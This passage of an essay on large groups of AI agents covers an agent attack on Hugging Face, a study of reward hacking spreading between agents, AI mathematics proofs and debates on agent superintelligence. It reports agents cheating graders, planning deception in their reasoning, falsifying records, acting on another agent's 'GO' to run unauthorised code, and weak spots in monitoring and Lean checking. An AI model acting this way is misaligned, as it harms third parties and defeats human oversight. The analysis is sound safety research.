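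GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. But people alone could not have done the work in six days.

People were able to trace the main events about six weeks after they happened, with a lot of AI help. The sequence of the attack is fairly certain because several records agree on it, including those of Hugging Face. Judgements about the agents' motives are less certain because they depend more on how the AI analysts chose and summarised examples. The agreed scope also left out the earlier message boards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential passages from the published text,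 but the investigators write that nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where they noted it.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Unlike an accident, a controlled experiment can show what would have happened if the agents had not seen one another's messages. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 such experiments, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

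Each agent had to write a short program. One of the tests that checked the program was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Among copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

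Vaid varied one thing at a time to find out why. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna copied a cheat most often when the record marked it "accepted", but most also copied one marked "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Seeing a cheat seems to suggest to agents that cheating is allowed and to show them how to do it. Rejecting the work removes much of that suggestion but leaves the method visible, so a company that catches a cheat should also keep other agents from seeing it.

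In new teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the shared record contained anything they could copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on the same problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

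That last comparison probably overstates the effect of a cheating neighbour somewhat. If cheating was easier in some networks than in others, agents in those networks would have had more cheating neighbours and would also have cheated more themselves, whatever their neighbours did. The experiments that changed only a label, or only the contents of the record, are better evidence that seeing cheating causes agents to cheat.

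Warnings reduced cheating. When the planted honest agents told their neighbours that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

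The effect also seems to depend on what is in an agent's current conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not, even though the shared record for the new problem was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Starting each task with a fresh agent may therefore remove much of this carry-over, while clearing the shared record alone does not. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

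Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite in a different set-up, where an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often cheating spreads in ordinary work.

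### What testing agents one at a time leaves out

Companies usually test a model by running one copy at a time. Suppose a share e of the agents in a group have seen a cheat. If agents that haven't seen one cheat at rate a, and agents that have seen one cheat at rate b, the rate for the whole group is

(1 − e) × a + e × b

With Vaid's figures of 2% and 44%, the group's rate is 2% if no agent has seen a cheat, 23% if half have, and 44% if all have. Testing agents in isolation measures a but not b or e, and e is not a property of the model because it depends on who can see whose work.

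The number of cheats can also grow in a way that studying any single agent would not reveal. Let R be the average number of further cheats that each cheat leads to. If R is 0.5, one cheat leads on average to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 cheats, including the first, before the spread stops. If R is 2, the total after five steps is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. A company could raise R from 0.5 to 2 without changing the model, by letting four times as many agents see each piece of work. In real networks, growth slows as agents run out of neighbours who have not yet cheated, but the danger of crossing R = 1 is the same.

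An agent can also stop being cautious when another agent writes to it. OpenAI describes one that held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Testing the first agent alone would have shown that it hesitated, but not that another agent's message could end its hesitation.

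Reading each agent's transcript while the group was working would probably have been enough in July, since hundreds of agents wrote that they were cheating or acting outside their task. It would work less well if a group divided a harmful project into parts that each looked harmless. One agent might collect public information about a company, another might write a program, and a third might run it without being told its purpose. A monitor would have to read the messages between them and compare transcripts to see the connection.

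### Can people still read what agents write?

Stories about AI systems with secret languages go back at least to 2017, when newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots that had invented one. Facebook's researchers had trained programs to negotiate, rewarding good deals but not good English, so the programs drifted into repetitive, broken sentences. The researchers then adjusted the training to keep the language normal. In a video that spread widely in 2025, two voice assistants on a telephone call switched from speech to beeping. Their programmers had told them to switch, and the beeps used a published method for sending data as sound.

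The July incident provides better evidence, because nobody had told the agents how to write to one another. They mostly used clipped English with the words joined by underscores. The board limited message length, which probably encouraged this. Many entries looked like gibberish but were pieces of files in standard formats, and the investigators could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. On 13 July some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages after one agent had impersonated another by mistake. The signatures proved who had written a message but did not hide its contents.

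Wijk and colleagues still found many messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. They could not work out what one agent meant by "bind forge", for example. Other agents often understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The agents also developed their own vocabulary, such as calling an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag in a way that it thought the grader would punish.

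This is compressed language rather than a private code. Hospital specialists also write notes that outsiders cannot follow, without meaning to hide anything. Agents could drift further toward such shorthand without intending to deceive, because short messages take less computation and their readers share so much context. The incident does not rule out hidden meanings in ordinary-looking text, which would be difficult to detect. The investigators checked a sample of the other 18.8 million entries in the same storage area and saw nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

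The agents' private reasoning was more informative than their messages. It was often terse, but in it the agents bluntly stated their plans, including plans to deceive the grader. Although they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, they seemed not to expect a grader to read their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning.

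That restraint matters because of earlier work Vaid describes by Baker and colleagues (2025), who added a monitor of a model's reasoning to its training reward. Under strong training, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed its intention. A model's reasoning can also leave out the real cause of a decision without any training to hide it. Vaid's agents often said they had cheated because the team's record showed the method was acceptable, but Vaid treats the experiments that changed the labels as stronger evidence than these explanations.

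In this case, at least, people in mid-2026 could still learn a lot from what agents wrote. The July transcripts did not contain the lists of numbers that replace English reasoning in *AI 2027*. Whether this will last is uncertain. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could get worse as AI systems improve. It covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. Readable reasoning helps with all three, so losing it would make it harder to follow agents as they work and to trace what they have done.

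### Ten agents to a person, or reports on thousands

Some commentators think a person can supervise only a handful of agents. In September 2026, Davenport put the number at perhaps ten. At that ratio, the 1,200 agents on the message board would have needed 120 supervisors, and the 10,000 or so that worked on OpenAI's fluid-flow problem would have needed 1,000. Needing that many supervisors would remove much of the reason for using agents.

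The usual reply is that nobody has to watch every agent. A supervisor can read a random sample of transcripts, summaries of the rest, and reports from other AI systems. Large companies work in much the same way, since no chief executive reads every email.

Samples are good at finding common behaviour, and a larger sample is more likely to include at least one misbehaving agent. Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents. Once 1,200 of them, or 4%, had used the board, a sample of 100 agents would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one that had used it. Three hours after the board began, when 53 agents had posted on it, the chance of including one of those would have been about 16%. The chance of including the agent that first found the weakness in Hugging Face's systems would have been 0.3%. Samples could have revealed that something was wrong before the attack, but they would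 probably have missed the individual actions that made it possible.

Finding rare events requires reading everything, and only AI systems can do that for groups of this size. The reply to Davenport therefore holds only if the summarising AI receives complete and genuine records, recognises what is important in them, and reports it honestly. Each of these conditions was in some doubt in August, because the first set of transcripts was incomplete and included false entries, the analysts overlooked important facts, and their model had taken part in the attack.

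Summaries of summaries make omissions more likely. If an AI system keeps an important fact 90% of the time, the fact has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of surviving three layers of summary. A single decisive action may be more likely to be lost than widespread behaviour, which has many chances to be included.

A second summariser would help if it made different mistakes from the first. A copy of the first would probably overlook many of the same things, and the same problem lowers a group's effective team size. The second analyst in the Hugging Face investigation made the report on the harmful code change worse. Two of Drexler's conditions are that AI systems checking one another should differ in training and share no goal. An analyst that reads transcripts written by copies of itself fails the first condition, and one that comes to sympathise with the agents may fail the second.

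Supervisors can measure some of these weaknesses. They could add 50 invented incidents to the transcripts without telling the summarising AI, and count how many appear in its report. If it mentions 40, it finds about 80% of incidents like those. They could also read a few transcripts in full and compare them with the summaries. Supervisors would learn little from either method about kinds of misbehaviour that no one has thought of, or about a summariser that can recognise when someone is testing it.

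Reports also have to arrive in time for people to act on them. After the incident, OpenAI began to require monitors on all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like the automatic pause that stopped the fall in futures prices in 2010, this rule sets in advance what happens when people cannot understand the situation quickly enough.

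The time staff spend on alerts depends on how often the monitor is wrong. With 30,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly raised a severe alert about one in 1,000 of them each day would produce 30 false alarms, or up to 15 hours of work. If it were wrong about one in 100, it would produce 300, and staff would feel pressure to ignore them or raise the threshold. A company can let one person supervise far more than ten agents, but how many more depends largely on how accurate its monitors are and whether it is willing to stop valuable work that may turn out to be harmless.

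## September to November 2026: Thousands of agents on open mathematics problems

Less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and they solved it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, but for about 90 years nobody could establish whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

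The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. Its energy stays finite because the fast region keeps shrinking. In a simplified example, the speed doubles at each stage while the region's length, width and height all halve. Energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, so each stage multiplies it by ⅛ × 4 = ½. If each stage also takes half as long as the last, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time, and the speed grows without bound. The result is about the equations, since real water consists of molecules and cannot do this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the result has no immediate practical consequences.

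The official problem has four versions, and settling any one of them solves it. Versions A and B state that a flow without an outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D state that a flow can break down when a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI's agents proved C and D.

### How the agents reached a proof

On 1 September, a few days after OpenAI started training a new model, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages with others in their group. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of a problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received versions A and B, and others received C and D.

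Giving the two sides to separate groups was sensible, because agents that learned from the same literature may all lean towards the same answer. For a long time, the literature leaned towards the wrong one. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid whose work both AI-assisted teams built on, told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up.

One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and proved that this fluid can blow up even with no outside force. OpenAI's staff had not expected this. They decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the large problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave those agents the Euler result. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

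Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new instructions. The group that succeeded had received such instructions and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier and less capable model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

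People therefore made the strategic decisions. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made one problem more promising, and decided when the groups should share ideas. They could do this without reading most of the agents' mathematics, much as the head of a laboratory decides which projects to fund. They relied on Codex for the ideas themselves, so an insight that Codex overlooked would probably have stayed in the group that had it. Keeping the groups apart at first also helped, because agents that copy one another's mistakes have a smaller effective team size.

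Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for a year with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. He alleged that OpenAI began its attempt after hearing about their results, and asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts the two had put into Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that it acted on a rumour but denies seeing their work before they released it. It wrote at the time that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

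### What it would take to read the agents' work

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 98 billion words, in solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,250 years to read it all. Keeping up with the agents as they wrote would have taken about 74,000 people reading nonstop for 88 hours.

The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, an average of 8.5 a second and nearly 40 times as many as the July agents posted on their main board. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so most of the 130 billion tokens were presumably reasoning, calculations and code that the agents did not share. If the average message had 50 words, one person could read them all in four and a half years, and a team of 50 could do it in about a month.

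The finished proof, in a 200-page paper of 80,000 words, would be less than a millionth of what the agents wrote. Mathematicians read proofs much more slowly than 250 words a minute and may spend a day on one difficult page. Even at that rate, one person could work through 200 pages in a year.

How much of the rest someone needs to read depends on what they want to know. A mathematician can check or understand the result from the proof alone, as with an ordinary paper. Someone tracing how the agents found the proof could work backwards from it and skip most of the attempts that led nowhere. But someone checking whether the agents did anything they shouldn't have needs to read the failed attempts too, because the trouble in July began there.

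OpenAI writes that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. With this many messages, a monitor that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 would have raised a false alarm every two minutes.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, but people still have to check that the theorem it accepted is the one they wanted.

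Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is as a claim about all "natural numbers", but that version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

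People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse, because the proof then succeeds. In the Navier–Stokes problem, much depends on the word "smooth". By 2023, Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved that a version of the Euler equations can blow up under a force that is not smooth. If the formal version of the problem had allowed such a force, the agents might have proved something much closer to what was already known, and Lean would have accepted it. People have to rule this out by comparing each formal definition with the official wording of the problem.

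This comparison is easy when the definitions are already in Mathlib, a library of Lean mathematics that experts have reviewed. Otherwise it can be a large job. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, and an error in any of them could change the statement's meaning.

A proof in Lean may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that one of its models had written. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader might assume it did. Formal checking would still have helped elsewhere in the release. OpenAI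 withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code.

The kernel can also have bugs, and a serious one could let it accept a false proof. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents have become very good at finding them, and Lean's developers published two accounts of such bugs in August. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the worry that an agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

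The main protection is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Another checker helps if its faults are unrelated to the first one's, but a flaw in the rules they share would get past all of them. To address this, Breitner supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

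### How much of the new mathematics people understand

A result found by an AI in July 2026 shows how different checking a result can be from understanding it. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) can easily be undone by subtracting the square of the second number from the first, which gives back x. Its Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus that measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions, is the same nonzero number everywhere. The conjecture states that every map with this property can be undone by another map of the same kind.

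Researchers using the AI model Fable found a map in three dimensions that passes the test but cannot be undone. To check this counterexample, one calculates the determinant and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a blind search. Someone who does the calculation learns that the conjecture is false, but not what led to this particular map or how to find others. Tao calls the work of answering such questions "digestion".

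Mathematicians can sometimes understand an AI's proof quickly. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about prime numbers. Within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists had worked through the argument and begun to explore its consequences. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected familiar ideas in a surprising way. It also used techniques developed by two of the mathematicians studying it, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, which must have helped them follow it.

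The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain tasks, is a similar case. A startup's research system proved it in early November, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood the proof, which had also been checked in Lean.

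Mathematicians seem to understand OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof less well than the quasi-Riemann proof. The shrinking vortex is easy to picture, and they know which earlier research the proof builds on. But in mid-October, Quanta Magazine still described the quasi-Riemann proof as unusual among recent AI proofs because experts had unpacked it.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's work shows how much labour it takes to make a correct proof readable. By 22 August they had a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force, verified in Lean. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated version "the most horrendous I have ever read". They spent the following weeks rewriting the argument and had not finished when they released it on 7 September, with an apology for the state of one of the papers.

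Even so, Buckmaster could explain the main ideas to Tao (2026) over the phone. The method starts with a smooth flow and adds small, fine ripples to one part of it. The larger currents amplify the ripples exponentially, while the ripples hardly affect the larger currents. Just before the blowup, the ripples take over and become the currents that amplify the next, still finer set. Tao called the conversation "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Hardwig's physicists could likewise question a colleague about an unfamiliar part of their experiment, but when only agents have worked through a proof, there is no such colleague to question.

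On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge went further than OpenAI by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof of unforced blowup for the Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked these and a third result by how well digested they were. He ranked the Euler proof first because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes paper was "technically human-readable" and its strategy was clear, but it still needed a proper write-up.

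That strategy is to find an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. For example, 1.414² is slightly less than 2 and 1.415² is slightly more, so the exact square root of 2 must lie between 1.414 and 1.415, even though nobody can write out all its digits. For Navier–Stokes, the approximate solution is a flow that repeatedly turns into a smaller, faster copy of itself. As with the four-colour theorem, people can understand why such a proof works without being able to check the calculations by hand.

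Whether poorly digested proofs matter depends on why people wanted the problem solved. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasts or climate models, whose makers already know from experience what the equations can and cannot do. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the methods they hoped to develop by working on it. Tao feared that a solution generated mainly by AI could "contaminate" the problem as a source of new advances, presumably because fewer people would work on it once the answer was known.

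That has not happened so far, because Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a stronger result ten weeks later. But they had started work before OpenAI did, so their result is weak evidence about whether others will take up a problem that AI has already solved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The third result on Tao's list, also released on 20 November, was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones.

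If that is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π) once x is larger than a few thousand. For one million, this limit is about 550. There are actually 78,498 primes up to one million, and the estimate is too high by about 130.

AI systems approached the proof in stages. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The quasi-Riemann result followed in October and ruled out zeros in a strip beside the region where mathematicians already knew there were none.

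Alpöge's timeline for the full proof runs from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his note, in which he describes a partnership with Claude. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

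The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts m times, there are at most d ÷ m solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each solution counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

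Mathematicians differentiate a polynomial to tell whether a zero repeats, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to one million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

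He published the proof only as Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments. Yet checking it took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the tests that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran on the day of the release, with help from Claude Code. One independent checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

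The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted it. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which number theory experts had carefully reviewed. Because the statement is short enough for people to read, it was easy to check that it expressed the intended claim, which is the most difficult part of checking other formal proofs.

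Mathematicians are still far from understanding the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary prose ran to about 60,000 pages, according to Alpöge, who had first said more than 250,000 and then admitted that he was joking. A mathematician who read ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 24 years to finish it. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier concludes that nobody can explain it from beginning to end.

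The proof's length may make its ideas seem harder than they are. Alpöge thinks most of the text will prove unnecessary, and mathematicians eventually found a simpler version of the four-colour proof too. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern research on the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and other fields that mathematicians have built since the 1960s. If he is right, the proof is closer to Vinge's "weak superhumanity" than to thoughts beyond human reach, because experts already know much of the theory and the difficulty comes from how much of it the argument combines. Nobody will know until someone has extracted the main line of the argument.

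### Did the problems need thousands of agents?

The Navier–Stokes run produced the most impressive result so far from a very large group of agents, but it does not show how much the group's size contributed. OpenAI has not published a run in which fewer agents tried the same problem with the same model. Without one, nobody can calculate the collaboration gain, which compares a group's performance with the best a single agent could do with the same resources.

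Even a lucky success would look the same from outside. The table shows the chance that at least one agent finds a proof, assuming that the agents work independently and that Lean reliably identifies a correct proof.

| Chance that one agent succeeds | Chance with 100 agents | Chance with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 86% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% |

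In the first row, 100 of the 10,000 agents would be enough, while in the second the other 9,900 make nearly all the difference. The success in September is strong evidence against the third row, but it barely helps distinguish the first two, because 10,000 agents would probably succeed in either case. The real calculation would be more complicated, because the agents also exchanged messages and built on one another's results.

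Other things could account for much of the success. OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. Staff steered the agents towards the most promising problem. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked out a strategy that, according to Quanta Magazine, lacked one major step. The rumour also suggested that a solution was within reach. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares this with computer security, where hearing that a bug exists can now be enough for someone to find it using agents.

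Much smaller efforts also produced major results in 2026. Nearly 100 agents were enough for the Euler equations. 0dev's *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Claude used 60 subagents and 31 million tokens in the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 4,000 times as many tokens. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on more than 370 of them, or about 9%.

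A model given a single prompt can still start other agents to help it. But a single prompt does mean that, for most of these problems, nobody moved agents between groups or merged their ideas. The results also vary greatly in importance, and OpenAI chose the list, so the 9% is not a success rate for open problems in general.

The closest comparison for Navier–Stokes itself is Buckmaster and Alpöge, who proved the harder version, without a force, by working closely with AI over many months. Two mathematicians who understand the field can notice a promising idea early and abandon a bad one, which may replace a lot of undirected searching. But Tao describes their use of AI as heavy, and they finished ten weeks after OpenAI, when they had better models and could read OpenAI's proof. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof is about ideas rather than numbers of agents, so it is little evidence either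 way.

The clearest benefit of using 10,000 agents was speed. If all of them had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years and a group of 100 about a year. These figures assume that all the work could be done in parallel, but some of it couldn't, because the agents needed the Euler result before they could build on it. Still, even if half the agents' work was wasted, no small group running at the same speed could have done the rest in four days.

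OpenAI probably has the data to learn more, because its groups varied in size. It could compare how often small and large groups reached the same intermediate results, and how many tokens they used. A better test would use the same model throughout and have groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents each work on the same set of unsolved problems, with the same total budget for each group. If the small groups eventually solved as many problems as the large ones, the large groups' only advantage would be speed.

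Such tests are still expensive. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of computing at several million dollars. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same run would cost about $6,300 in five years. Thousands of university departments could then afford one, and correct proofs could start to appear much faster than mathematicians can understand them.

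## 2026: The dispute over whether many agents add up to superintelligence

OpenAI has not shown how much the number of agents contributed to its Navier–Stokes proof, so the run is consistent with very different expectations about what a million agents could do. Several researchers at Google think large groups of agents could become superintelligent. Sceptics reply that adding agents mostly produces answers sooner, and that only a limited number of agents in a group can do useful work at once.

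### The case from Google DeepMind

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, the coordination of many agents, and AI that improves AI. Progress on one route could speed up the others. They imagine millions or billions of AI systems, each with only ordinary human ability but running orders of magnitude faster than now. They find it hard to argue that these systems together would fall short of superintelligence, and think the main question is whether companies can keep adding chips and energy for long enough.

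This conclusion is not obvious. Genewein and colleagues' definition requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A billion fast workers might still lack the ability to do this. For example, a billion people with average mathematical talent might never prove a theorem that a few hundred specialists could prove in a decade. A lot therefore depends on how the group organises its work, which Genewein and colleagues treat as a separate question.

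Specialisation could help a group get around the limits of any one system, such as how much text it can read at once or what it has learned. A company could train one instance on many lifetimes' worth of simulated experience in a branch of chemistry, start as many copies as it needed, and stop them when the work was done. A university would take decades to train as many chemists.

Markets could coordinate agents that belong to different owners. Prices would show which work was worth doing, and each agent would need to consider only the offers it received. Genewein and colleagues write that such a system's behaviour might "surpass the comprehension of any individual participant", and the participants include the agents. Even then, people might still be able to check results or trace events afterwards, as regulators did with the market crash of 2010. Such markets do not exist yet. The Harvard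 auction system they cite has groups of only 10 to 17 agents, so a person could read every bid.

A group of agents could also have strong central control. People need many layers of management because they communicate slowly. A company needs three layers of managers between its chief executive and 10,000 workers if each manager can oversee ten people, but only one layer if each can oversee 100. Agents exchange text much faster than people talk, so a central agent might manage with very few layers. It would still have to handle everything the other agents sent it, and central agents in early systems often failed to do this once the group grew beyond about thirty.

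These advantages partly conflict. Copies of one model are the easiest agents to coordinate, because they start with the same knowledge and interpret instructions in the same way, but they are also the most likely to make the same mistakes. Human groups get variety from specialisation. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far copies could match that variety if they differ only in their instructions and background material.

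Their most ambitious suggestion is that the gains could compound. Specialists need fewer resources to do the same work, and the group can use what it saves to support more specialists, in niches it previously lacked the resources to fill. They point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to spend his days farming or hunting, even if he had owned every earlier physics book. If each round of specialisation let a group do 10% more with the same resources, ten rounds would let it do about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) times as much, compared with 1.1 times if only the first round worked.

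Nobody knows whether later rounds would help as much as the first. Genewein and colleagues say that this kind of growth could play a major or a minor role, and that people do not understand well how new abilities emerge in large groups of agents. Their argument establishes that groups are a plausible route to superintelligence, but not how likely that route is to work.

### A society instead of a single mind

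In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who work with a research team at Google, expect intelligence to grow "like a city" as eight billion people interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. One person might direct many agents in the morning and join a mixed team of people and agents in the afternoon. They reject the usual picture of one enormous mind that keeps improving itself.

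In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of cooperating, not from better brains. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing and law let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and conclude that the system was more intelligent than he was.

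In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) extend the comparison to biology, where single cells combined into larger organisms. They suggest that human-level AI may come from a society of agents that can do more together than any one model can.

The most direct evidence in the March essay comes from single models. When models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason about a hard problem, they often write something like a conversation, questioning and correcting themselves from different points of view. Evans and colleagues, who call this a "society of thought", had found that encouraging it improved accuracy, and that models did more of it when their training rewarded only correct answers.

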